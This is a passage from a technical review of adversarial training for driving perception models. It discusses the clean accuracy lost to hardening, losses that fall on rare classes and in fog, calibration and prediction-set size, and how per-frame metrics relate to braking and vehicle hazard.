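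Another rule is to set a limit on the loss of clean mAP, reject every version that exceeds it, and pick the most robust of the rest. With a limit of 5 points, none of the hardened detectors that Lébé and colleagues trained on Pascal VOC would qualify. RobustDet would, though the doubts about how attackers might deceive it still apply. On KITTI, the same limit would allow LipSSD, which loses 3 points and scores 65.3 under the label attack. A limit of 2 points would leave SLipSSD, which scores 53.8 under that attack.

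The rule makes the accuracy lost for robustness explicit, but the result depends on the attack used for the ranking. A detector that ranks first against pixel noise may do badly against a patch, so the ranking should use attacks the developer considers realistic. The limit also applies only to an average. KITTI's mAP averages three classes, so a loss of 2 points could mean that the cyclist score fell by 6 points while the car and pedestrian scores stayed the same.

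## Where the loss falls: rare classes and unusual conditions

A small loss of average accuracy can hide a large loss on one kind of object. In an invented test set with 1,000 cars and 20 wheelchair users, a detector with standard training finds 95% of the cars and 80% of the wheelchair users. After hardening, it finds 94% and 55%.

| Invented example | Present | Missed by standard detector | Missed by hardened detector |
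|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1,000 | 50 | 60 |
| Wheelchair users | 20 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 1,020 | 54 | 69 |

Recall is the share of the objects present that a detector finds. Overall recall falls only from 94.7% to 93.2%, but the number of missed wheelchair users rises from 4 to 9. A developer who checks only overall recall would not notice that the detector now misses nearly half of the wheelchair users.

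Clean mAP can hide most of such a loss too. If one of ten classes loses 25 points and the other nine lose 1 point each, the average falls by only 3.4 points. Scoring the rare class separately solves this only if the test set is large enough. When a detector finds 11 of 20 wheelchair users, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 34% and 74%.

### Why difficult classes lose more

Adversarial training can affect classes very differently even when they have the same number of training images. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks of up to 8/255. The network trained without attacks misclassified every attacked image.

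| Class | Clean error, standard | Clean error, hardened | Error under attack, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Cats lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robustness. However, the error on cats and the error on cars both roughly tripled, so the wider gap between classes could simply result from the network being less accurate.

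Xu and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer it with a task in which average accuracy barely changes. The task has two normally distributed classes, one of which is more spread out and so harder to classify. For example, suppose the compact class has mean −3 and standard deviation 1, and the spread-out class has mean +3 and standard deviation 2. The best ordinary boundary lies at about −0.78 and misclassifies 1.3% of the compact class and 3.0% of the spread-out class.

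An attacker who can shift every point by 1 can move both classes closer to the boundary, by a full standard deviation for the compact class but only half of one for the spread-out class. The best robust boundary therefore moves away from the compact class, to about −0.34. On unmanipulated points, the error on the compact class falls to 0.4%, while the error on the spread-out class rises to 4.7%. The average rises only from 2.1% to 2.6%, so adversarial training can shift errors onto the harder class without raising the average error much.

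Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found the same pattern on ImageNet. They note that standard networks also have weak classes, and that adversarial training usually makes these weaker. The weak classes were almost the same in every network design they tried, and changing the optimiser made little difference. They conclude that the cause lies in the data, probably in classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs. Images of such classes lie close to the decision boundary, which makes it hard for a network to keep its answer constant within ε of every image.

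Ma and colleagues found in 2022 that training with a larger perturbation limit, ε, leads to larger differences between classes, according to *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024). *DAFA* (2024) describes the same finding as a trade-off between average robustness and class fairness, which becomes steeper as ε grows. Lowering ε, which recovers clean accuracy on average, may therefore help the weakest classes most.

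Training can also favour the weak classes directly. Benz and colleagues gave them more weight in the loss, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that this often reduced overall accuracy or robustness. Xu and colleagues raise the weight or the perturbation limit of a class when its error is too far above the average. Ma and colleagues penalise variance between classes. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* reports that CFA, which chooses separate training settings for each class, improves the least robust class while maintaining average performance.

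### What unequal class sizes add

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, but road data does not. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, prove for two normally distributed classes that the imbalance adds a loss of its own. In one version of the task by Tsipras and colleagues, which has strong and weak features, the errors on unmanipulated inputs are

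$$\text{rare class: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln R}{2s} - a\right) \qquad\quad \text{common class: } \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\ln R}{2s} - a\right)$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z, and R is the ratio of the common class's frequency to the rare class's. The distance a, in standard deviations, is how far each class lies from the midpoint between them in the features the classifier uses. The distance s is what remains of a after the attacks used in training. Standard training involves no attack, so s equals a.

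In the numerical example, a standard classifier has a = s = 4. A robust classifier has to ignore the weak features, which lowers a to 2, and the attack on the remaining features lowers s to 0.5.

| Classifier | Common to rare | Error on rare class | Error on common class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.4 to 1 | 0.009% | 0.001% |
| Robust | 1 to 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Robust | 7.4 to 1 | 50% | 0.003% |

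When the classes are the same size, adversarial training lowers accuracy on both by the same 2.3%. When the common class is 7.4 times as large as the rare one, almost the entire loss falls on the rare class. During training, the attack removes most of the evidence that separates the classes, and a classifier with weak evidence makes the fewest errors by predicting the common class in uncertain cases. It remains biased toward the common class on unmanipulated inputs, even though the evidence there is much stronger.

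In the same example, correcting the preference for the common class lowers total robust accuracy. A robust classifier trained as if both classes were equally frequent has an error of 2.3% on each class without an attack. Under the strongest permitted attack, its error rises to 31% on each, while the classifier that favours the common class has an error of 0.6% on that class and 93% on the rare one. Total robust accuracy falls because most inputs belong to the common class.

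These results assume unlimited data, so they don't depend on the rare class having too few training examples. In practice, that shortage is a further problem, because robust training needs more examples than standard training, as Schmidt and colleagues showed. The example is also deliberately extreme, and Hu and colleagues found that imbalance works quite differently when the data contains many extreme values. Their experiments suggest that the main effect extends to neural networks on real data.

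### Long-tailed adversarial training

A dataset has a long tail if a few classes contain most of the examples and many contain very few. Researchers create such datasets by removing images from standard ones. CIFAR-10-LT usually has an imbalance ratio of 50, so if the largest class keeps its 5,000 training images, the smallest has 100. The test images remain evenly divided among the classes.

In *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on this dataset with several methods. All scores are percentages of test images labelled correctly, with attacks of up to 8/255.

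| Training method | Clean, all classes | AutoAttack, all classes | Clean, tail class | PGD, tail class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.7 | 27.6 | 12.7 | 1.0 |
| TRADES | 45.8 | 27.0 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| AT-BSL | 68.4 | 32.3 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| RoBal | 70.5 | 28.8 | 70.4 | 33.1 |
| Self-distillation | 70.8 | 34.3 | 73.8 | 36.9 |

Ordinary adversarial training failed almost completely on the tail class, on both clean and attacked images. The comparison includes no standard network, so it is unclear how much of the 87% clean error comes from hardening rather than from having so few images. In a separate test with attacks of up to 2/255, the standard network was more robust on the tail classes than the hardened one. A rare class can therefore lose clean accuracy to hardening without gaining any protection.

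AT-BSL and RoBal both use a balanced softmax, which multiplies each class's share of the prediction by its number of training images before computing the loss. With 5,000 images in one class and 100 in another, the common class starts with a 50-to-1 advantage. The network has to learn to score the rare class high enough on its own images to overcome that advantage. The multiplication is dropped at test time, and the rare class benefits from the higher scores.

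Cho and colleagues add a teacher network:

1. Build a balanced training set by repeating images of rare classes and leaving out images of common ones.
2. Adversarially train a network of the same design on this set. It becomes the teacher.
3. Train the final network on the full dataset with balanced softmax, and also penalise it when its answers to altered images differ from the teacher's answers to the clean originals.

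The paper's summary claims an improvement of 20.3 points in robust accuracy on the tail class. That figure compares the networks at the end of training, when RoBal's network had already declined from its peak. At each method's best point, the advantage over RoBal is 3.8 points, as in the table.

Rebalancing does not appear to hurt the other classes as a group. If the tail scores refer only to the smallest class, the other nine averaged about 57% clean accuracy with ordinary adversarial training and 70% with self-distillation. But those nine include several fairly rare classes, which probably account for most of the gain. Cho and colleagues do not report a separate score for the most common classes, so those may still have lost accuracy.

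Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, criticise methods that identify weak classes by counting images. One of the weakest classes in their tests, class 3 (cat in the usual CIFAR-10 numbering), has many training images. TAET trains first on clean images, then switches to adversarial training. The adversarial stage uses a loss that averages over classes, penalises differences between them and gives extra weight to those with the highest loss.

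Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, instead vary the perturbation limit. Their method, RobustLT, trains class y with a limit of

$$\varepsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon + \alpha\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln K_y}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{\ln K}\big]}$$

K_y is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class y, and the expectation is an average over all training images, which keeps the average limit at ε. With α = 0.3 and ε = 8/255, the largest class gets a limit of 5.6/255. In a dataset like CIFAR-10-LT, where each class is smaller than the last by a constant factor, the smallest class gets about 13/255. The larger limit pushes the decision boundary away from the rare class and into the region of the common ones. The limits rise gradually from zero early in training.

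On CIFAR-10-LT, adding RobustLT to ordinary adversarial training of a WideResNet-28-10 raised clean accuracy over all classes from 58.3% to 61.6%. Zhang and colleagues measured robust accuracy on the rarest 80% of classes in CIFAR-100-LT, with an imbalance ratio of 10. RobustLT raised it from 13.3% to 16.3% with ordinary adversarial training, from 18.8% to 23.3% with AT-BSL, and from 13.2% to 18.0% with TAET. Without RobustLT, TAET was no better on these classes than ordinary adversarial training and worse than AT-BSL, although Wang and colleagues report that TAET outperforms AT-BSL. Part of the difference may come from the additional image augmentation that AT-BSL used in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

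RobustLT trains the common classes against weaker attacks, so they should lose mainly robustness. Zhang and colleagues discuss only averages over all classes and over the rare ones. With AWP, a stronger form of adversarial training, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT was 59.7% over all ten classes and 50.2% over the rarest eight, which implies about 98% for the two most common. Losing a few points from such a high starting point might be acceptable, but for a vehicle the two most common classes could be cars and pedestrians, which it encounters far more often than the others.

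### Classes that are easier to attack

A class can also be especially vulnerable to attack whether or not anyone has hardened the model. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, attacked four detectors that find objects in LiDAR point clouds and compared cars with a group of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The table shows the percentage by which attacks reduced average precision on nuScenes, a set of urban driving recordings.

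| Detector | Shifting points: cars | Shifting points: people | Adding points: cars | Adding points: people | Removing points: cars | Removing points: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.5 | 85.8 | 3.9 | 21.9 | 15.1 | 31.7 |
| FocalFormer3D | 38.9 | 81.5 | 7.8 | 31.8 | 20.6 | 34.8 |
| PillarNeSt | 20.2 | 38.9 | 32.2 | 54.8 | 24.6 | 41.1 |
| PointPillars | 10.0 | 23.9 | 85.4 | 36.5 | 25.9 | 17.7 |

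People and two-wheelers, as a group, lost more in ten of the twelve comparisons. Both exceptions involve PointPillars, the oldest of the four designs. A fourth attack, on the detectors' internal features, also affected this group more in all four detectors, while an attack without knowledge of the model had almost no effect on either group. The pattern is less consistent on Waymo, a second driving dataset, where some attacks reduced the score for cars more. The University of Wuppertal's *ECCV 2026 Paper Acceptance* (2026), which announced the study, therefore overstates the result by saying without qualification that pedestrians and cyclists "collapse first".

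Chandorkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the small size and simple shape of these objects in a point cloud. A pedestrian reflects few laser pulses, so displacing a few points changes much of the evidence for it. Rarity is a less likely cause, because pedestrians are common in city driving. The attacks mostly made detectors miss objects rather than report objects that did not exist.

The study doesn't compare hardened detectors with unhardened ones, so it provides no evidence that hardening lowers clean accuracy on pedestrians. It does show why a developer might want to harden a detector against attacks on pedestrian detection in particular. If hardening reduces clean accuracy most for difficult classes, the detector's accuracy could fall most for the people who most need the protection.

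### Fog and low contrast

Accuracy lost in unusual weather, like accuracy lost on rare classes, may barely change the average because it affects only a few conditions. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, under noise and many kinds of blur but reduced it in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy was 85.7% with standard training and 55.3% with adversarial training.

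They explain this in terms of spatial frequency. High frequencies in an image are fine details such as edges and texture, and low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness across larger areas. Noise and blur mainly disturb the fine details, while fog and low contrast mainly disturb the gradual changes. Adversarial training teaches a network to rely less on fine details, which an attacker can easily alter, and more on gradual changes.

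Several experiments support this account. When Yin and colleagues added noise only at the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. With high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained network did much better. Filtering fine details out of the input images also improved accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it in fog and at low contrast.

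This explanation is incomplete. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise that matched fog's mix of frequencies. This should have helped in fog, but accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog also removes contrast in a structured way, which random noise does not reproduce.

Hardened networks might also struggle in fog because of the perturbation limit used in training. An attacker with a limit of 8/255 can erase a contrast of 16 brightness levels by shifting the pedestrian and the background 8 levels each toward the other. If fog reduces a pedestrian's contrast from 60 levels to 15, adversarial training at that limit does little to encourage a detector to rely on the contrast that remains.

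*Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization* (2020) restates the fog and contrast result and reports that training a network to use only selected frequencies eases the problem. Its tests also used small networks on CIFAR images, so they do not show whether the finding holds for road scenes. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment, which trains on varied image transformations, improved accuracy under nearly all corruptions. But AutoAugment was designed to raise clean accuracy, not to stop attacks, so a developer who needs adversarial robustness would still have to add a defence and test the combination in fog.

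### How much is known about driving detectors

There is little direct evidence that hardening harms rare classes in driving detectors. Lébé and colleagues report only an average over classes for KITTI, and Li and colleagues report a clean score only for people, so neither result shows whether a hardened detector misses more wheelchair users than a standard one.

The classifier results could overstate the danger, because a detector that mislabels a wheelchair user as a pedestrian has still found a person for whom the vehicle must brake. They could also understate it, because a detector discards boxes with low confidence, so an uncertain label can become a complete miss. Road data is also much more imbalanced than the data in these experiments. A million cars and 500 wheelchair users would give a ratio of 2,000, compared with 50 in CIFAR-10-LT.

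The evidence on fog is also incomplete. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training at a limit of only 1/255 slightly raised a detector's score on COCO-C, but that score averages fog with noise, blur and other effects. Lechner and colleagues' adversarially trained networks failed in autumn and at night, but those networks steered a car rather than detecting objects.

Testing rare objects in rare conditions takes a lot of data. If one frame in fifty shows fog, a test set needs about 1,000 wheelchair users to include 20 in fog, and 20 are still too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. Recording such cases on purpose is more practical than waiting for them to occur, as long as the standard and hardened detectors run on the same recordings.

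## Calibration after adversarial training

Detectors discard low-confidence boxes, so a detector can locate a wheelchair user correctly and still fail to report her. Whether this happens depends partly on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated detector reports 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them are correct. Adversarial training changes a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, and results seem mixed on whether it improves or worsens calibration.

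### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, compute it by sorting N predictions into buckets of similar confidence and comparing each bucket's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\,\big|$$

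Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. For 60 of them, its average confidence is 0.95 and 57 are right, so its accuracy is also 0.95. For the other 40, its average confidence is 0.70, but 34 are right, an accuracy of 0.85. The gap of 0.15 applies to 40% of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

This model is underconfident, because it is right more often than its confidence implies. If only 22 of the 40 predictions had been right, the model would have been overconfident by 0.15, and the ECE would still have been 0.06. ECE therefore doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It also doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 85% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.85 has an ECE of zero.

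Vehicle software acts on detections whose confidence exceeds a threshold, and it also uses confidence to combine sensor readings. Suppose two sensors err independently and a person is equally likely to be present or absent. The software can then convert each probability p to a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), and add the logits. If LiDAR gives a 90% probability that a person is present and the camera gives 30%, the combined probability is 79%. If the camera's model is overconfident and gives 1% instead, the combined probability falls to 8% despite the LiDAR reading.

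Low confidence can also trigger a fallback, such as slowing down. An overconfident model triggers it too rarely and an underconfident one too often. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) makes the general point that underconfidence leads to needless interventions, and argues that adversarial training mainly corrects overconfidence and neglects underconfidence.

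### Less overconfident, yet underconfident

In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 robust classifiers from RobustBench with standard networks of the same architectures and found that the robust ones were consistently less overconfident, even on clean images. But in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) found that 14 of 15 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers were underconfident on clean images.

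Both results can be true because the two papers measure different things. Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence, o, as the average confidence of wrong answers, and underconfidence, u, as one minus the average confidence of right answers. Ledda and colleagues compare confidence with accuracy across all answers. For a model with accuracy a, the quantities are related by

$$\text{average confidence} - a \;=\; (1-a)\,o \;-\; a\,u$$

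| Invented example | Accuracy | Confidence when wrong (o) | Confidence when right (1 − u) | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 95% | 80% | 99% | 98% | +3 points |
| Hardened network | 85% | 50% | 70% | 67% | −18 points |

The hardened network in this example is less overconfident by the first definition, because its confidence when wrong falls from 80% to 50%. It is also underconfident overall by 18 points.

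Ledda and colleagues report signed calibration errors between −0.01 and 0.39 for the 15 classifiers. Their text and printed formula are inconsistent about which sign means underconfidence, but the size of the errors shows that it is the positive one. Hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers typically label more than 80% of images correctly, and a classifier that accurate cannot be overconfident by 39 points.

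Grabinski and colleagues note that hardening often fails to improve calibration on clean data. They report a mean ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for standard networks and 0.19 for hardened ones. The first figure does not fit the formula above, because a highly confident classifier that is right on most images cannot have an ECE of 0.67. These values are therefore not comparable with those in other papers.

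*Soften to Defend* (2024) reports that adversarial training improved calibration on clean CIFAR-10 images. This is compatible with the other findings because standard networks start out overconfident. A moderate drop in confidence brings it closer to their accuracy, while a large drop makes them underconfident. If the hardened network in the table had an average confidence of 83%, it would be underconfident by only 2 points and better calibrated than the standard one.

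### What determines the drop in confidence

Ledda and colleagues explain the drop with a task that has two classes, A and B, and some ambiguous images. Let z be the probability that an image belongs to class A. With unlimited data, standard training leads the network to give class A exactly this probability. Adversarial training leads it to give

$$\alpha = z - \beta\,(2z - 1)$$

where β is how far the attacker can shift the predicted probability. If z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the network gives class A a probability of only 0.74.

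The lower confidence prevents extreme losses. One in ten of these images belongs to class B, and for those the attacker lowers the probability that the network gives to B. A network that gives B a probability of 0.26 still gives it 0.06 after the attack. If it had given B its true probability of 0.10, the attacker could have reduced this to zero, making the loss infinite.

A larger ε usually lets the attacker shift predictions further, so under the formula, hardened networks should become less confident as ε grows. The formula unrealistically assumes that the attacker can shift every prediction by the same amount, so it predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

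With limited data, adversarially trained networks can also become overconfident on attacked images. *Soften to Defend* found that the expected calibration error (ECE) on attacked images rose steeply during adversarial training, even though calibration on clean images was better than after standard training. Training with softer labels reduced the ECE on attacked images.

Label smoothing is the simplest way to soften labels. For Z classes and a smoothing strength s, it changes the target probability of the correct class from 1 to 1 − s + s/Z and gives each other class s/Z. With ten classes and s = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. Training on these targets lowers the network's confidence, which improves calibration if the network is overconfident but worsens it if the network is already underconfident.

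Qin and colleagues found that standard networks are generally most overconfident on images whose predicted class a small perturbation can change. Their method therefore smooths the labels of these images more, and adjusts the amount of smoothing when confidence and accuracy differ on a validation set. But the target for the correct class cannot exceed 1, so the method can do little for an adversarially trained network that is already underconfident when trained on ordinary labels.

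The loss function also affects how confident a network is. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) found in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* that TRADES and MART spread probability more evenly across the classes on attacked images than ordinary adversarial training does. With TRADES, a network can reduce the penalty for inconsistent predictions by being less confident about both clean and attacked images.

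Architecture can affect confidence as much as adversarial training does. In the comparison by Grabinski and colleagues, two designs had unusually low confidence both with and without adversarial training: one that normalises its internal features and one that combines three networks. If an adversarially trained model is less confident than a standard model of a different design, the difference may therefore come from the architecture rather than the training.

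### Larger or smaller prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one, and the set is meant to contain the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It uses separate labelled images to choose the cut-off for including a label, so the rate is guaranteed only if new images come from the same distribution as those.

Smaller conformal prediction sets are more useful, but the literature seems to disagree about how adversarial training affects their size. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) cites Liu and colleagues as finding that adversarial training enlarges the sets, even for clean images. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) reports that it makes them smaller.

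The main results of Liu and colleagues show how much depends on whether the images are under attack:

| Model and test images | Mean set size, CIFAR-10 | Mean set size, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean | 1.03 | 2.39 |
| Standard, attacked | nearly 10 | nearly 100 |
| Hardened, attacked | 2.54 | 14.29 |

Under attack, the standard model's sets contain almost every class and are useless, while the hardened model's sets still rule out most classes. Qian and Xing also compared the models only under attack, with test limits from 2/255 to 22/255. In both experiments, hardening made the sets smaller under attack. The enlargement that Cresswell describes on clean images is consistent with this, and it may matter more for a vehicle that is rarely attacked.

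Liu and colleagues mainly compare forms of adversarial training. They say that TRADES and MART often enlarge the prediction sets, although both improve robust accuracy. Their results under AutoAttack support this for MART on all four datasets, but for TRADES only on a dataset of bird photographs, where the mean set size rose from 17.75 to 22.29 labels. TRADES made the sets slightly smaller on the other three. Under an attack designed to make the model uncertain, however, TRADES gave larger sets on CIFAR-100, with 27.67 labels compared with 23.82.

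The papers also disagree about the cause. Liu and colleagues find that spreading probability more evenly enlarges the sets. Penalising an even spread during training reduced their mean size on CIFAR-100 from 14.29 to 13.29, while label smoothing increased it on Caltech-256 from 43.20 to 46.39. Qian and Xing conclude that hardening makes sets smaller because it spreads probability more evenly. Judging by their own theorem, the sets more plausibly shrink because a hardened model gives the correct class a higher probability under attack.

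Qian and Xing used single-step FGSM for both training and testing. As Mądry and colleagues found, such training can leave a network with no resistance to PGD, so a stronger attack might produce much larger sets. Liu and colleagues, like Qian and Xing, also attacked the images used to choose the cut-off, and they acknowledge that this assumes the attack is known in advance. Qian and Xing relax the assumption slightly by varying ε, and find that a stronger attack on those images makes the sets contain the correct label more often.

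### A pedestrian below the threshold

Lower confidence can make a detector miss objects even if it still ranks them correctly. In the following invented example, hardening halves the logit of every score:

| Detection | Standard score | Hardened score |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Cyclist | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Shadow mistaken for a person | 0.60 | 0.55 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the standard detector keeps the pedestrian and the hardened one drops her. Both rank the four detections in the same order. Average precision depends on this order and not on the scores themselves, so both detectors could have the same clean mAP.

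A new threshold repairs the problem. Halving the logit of 0.7 gives a score of 0.60, and at this threshold the hardened detector keeps the pedestrian and still rejects the shadow. Temperature scaling repairs the scores themselves by dividing every logit by a constant T:

$$p_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{logit}(p)/T}}$$

Developers choose T using labelled images held out from training. A T above 1 lowers confidence in the reported detections, and a T below 1 raises it. In the example, T = 0.5 doubles the logits and restores the pedestrian's score to 0.80. Adjusting T is the better repair if other software also uses the scores, for instance to combine camera and LiDAR data.

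Changing the detection threshold or applying temperature scaling cannot help if adversarial training makes a detector score a false object above a real one. For example, if a pedestrian scores 0.55 and a shadow scores 0.60, any threshold that keeps the pedestrian also keeps the shadow, and no temperature can reverse their order. A single temperature also cannot correct a rare class whose scores have fallen more than those of other classes.

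Grabinski and colleagues found that on clean CIFAR images, confidence separated right from wrong answers about equally well in adversarially trained and standard networks. Rescaling confidence may therefore correct much of the calibration error on CIFAR. On clean ImageNet images, confidence separated right from wrong answers better in the standard network than in the few adversarially trained ones they tested. This suggests that adversarial training made confidence less reliable for ranking right answers above wrong ones, which rescaling cannot fix.

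These results come from image classifiers. Calibrating detectors is more complicated because their confidence should reflect whether the box is in the right place as well as whether the label is correct. Many detectors also discard low-confidence boxes early, and temperature scaling cannot recover them. A developer recalibrating a hardened detector should therefore keep these boxes until after rescaling.

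### Corrections under attack and in new conditions

A temperature that corrects underconfidence on clean images also raises the confidence of wrong answers. If an attack makes the hardened detector report a nonexistent pedestrian with a score of 0.70, a temperature of 0.5 raises that score to 0.84.

*The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) shows how badly a fixed threshold can fail under attack. It tested a model that decides whether an image is AI-generated, a yes-or-no judgement like a detector's objectness score. An attack confined to a band at the bottom of the image raised the share of generated images that the model accepted as real from 1.0% to 35.6%, and the model's expected calibration error under attack was about 0.25. But the probability that a generated image received a higher score than a real one fell only from 99.7% to 93.8%, so a different threshold would have caught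 many of the fakes. To use one, the operator would have to know that an attack was under way or accept more false alarms on ordinary images.

An attacker can also target confidence without changing any labels. In an example from *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, a small perturbation lowered a standard network's confidence in a correctly labelled photograph of a Samoyed dog from 40.1% to 2.3%. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) warns that developers who monitor only accuracy would miss such attacks. On a vehicle, these attacks could trigger needless fallbacks or make the software trust a doubtful detection.

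Hardening a model probably offers some protection against attacks on its confidence. Ledda and colleagues argue that an attacker has less room to change a hardened model's confidence in either direction. Confidence is hard to lower if the attacker cannot push the image towards the decision boundary, and hard to raise to a given level if it starts out low.

But the protection may depend on the type of attack. Under PGD, Grabinski and colleagues' standard networks were more confident when wrong than when right, while the hardened networks' confidence still distinguished right predictions from wrong ones. The paper is inconsistent about Squares, a black-box attack that changes the image at random, and about corruptions such as noise. According to its results section, the hardened networks' confidence was more informative in both cases, but according to its discussion, the two groups were equally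 good. Any advantage outside the attacks used in training is therefore uncertain.

Ordinary changes in conditions can also undo a correction. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that better calibration on data like the training set usually does not carry over to data that differs from it. A calibration temperature chosen on daytime images may therefore be wrong at night or in fog, so developers should check it separately in each condition.

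### Miscalibration that looks like robustness

Extreme confidence can also make a model seem robust when it is not. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with models that classify short texts. One model labelled 89.0% of film reviews correctly, but only 17.8% under an attack that replaces words. The researchers applied a very low temperature, which raised the model's average confidence to almost 100% without changing any of its answers. Accuracy under the same attack rose to 54.4%.

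The attack failed more often because it searches for changes that lower the model's confidence. If the confidence stays near 100% whatever the attacker tries, the search has almost no information to guide it. Croce and Hein had exposed a similar problem in an image classifier by rescaling its output scores.

Training can cause the same effect by accident. Raina and colleagues tested a form of adversarial training that rescales gradients, and it produced a model that was almost 100% confident in nearly every answer, so adversarial training does not always lower confidence. The model scored 56.5% under the word-replacement attack, but most of the apparent gain in robustness from such extreme confidence disappeared after recalibration. Raina and colleagues recommend testing every model at different temperatures before accepting a claim of robustness, since an attacker can rescale the scores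 too. The same precaution makes sense for a hardened detector after temperature scaling, because a T below 1 could weaken the test attack without making the detector harder to fool.

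## From test accuracy to vehicle behaviour

Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and mAP score every image separately, but a vehicle records dozens of images of the same pedestrian and only has to recognise her in time to brake. Her detection score may fall below the threshold in one frame and rise above it in the next. These metrics therefore do not measure the hazard rate, which is how often a dangerous event occurs per hour or kilometre of driving.

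### Braking distance and persistent errors

Braking distance determines the last useful moment for a detection. A vehicle that travels at speed v and brakes with a constant deceleration a needs

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) stops in 15 m under hard braking (6.0 m/s²) and 26 m under gentler braking (3.4 m/s²), excluding reaction time. Missing a pedestrian at 60 m does no harm if the detector finds them at 40 m, but a first detection at 10 m is too late for the car to stop before reaching them.

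Driving systems usually have a tracker between the detector and the brakes. This software links detections of the same object across frames. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested settings from Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* With these settings, the tracker accepts an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses her in six given frames is one in a million.

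Now suppose another detector finds nine out of ten pedestrians in every frame but never finds the tenth, who wears dark clothes against a dark background. Its recall is also 90%. But the vehicle using it doesn't react to one pedestrian in ten, and more frames don't help because the detector misses the same pedestrian in each one.

Hardening a detector can add errors that persist across frames or errors scattered across single frames. Errors on rare classes or in fog are probably more persistent than others, because the object and the weather change little during an approach. A small loss of clean mAP from persistent errors could therefore be more dangerous than a larger loss from scattered ones.

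The same reasoning applies to combining sensors. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. If the same people are hard for both to detect, for example because a parked car hides most of their bodies, the rate could be as high as 1%.

### Hardened networks on a real robot

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested how hardening changes the behaviour of a robot that follows a person. One network recognises the hand gestures that switch the robot on and off. The other converts LiDAR scans into movements to keep the robot about a metre from its operator. The researchers tested each version of the two networks in seven scenarios, including direct sunlight for the gesture network and a narrow hallway for the LiDAR network.

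| Network | Training | Clean validation accuracy | Result over seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | Standard | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures | Adversarial, ε = 1/255 | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures | Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
| Following | Standard | 84.7% | 7 scenarios passed |
| Following | Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 scenarios passed |
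| Following | Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 scenarios passed |
| Following | Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 scenarios passed |

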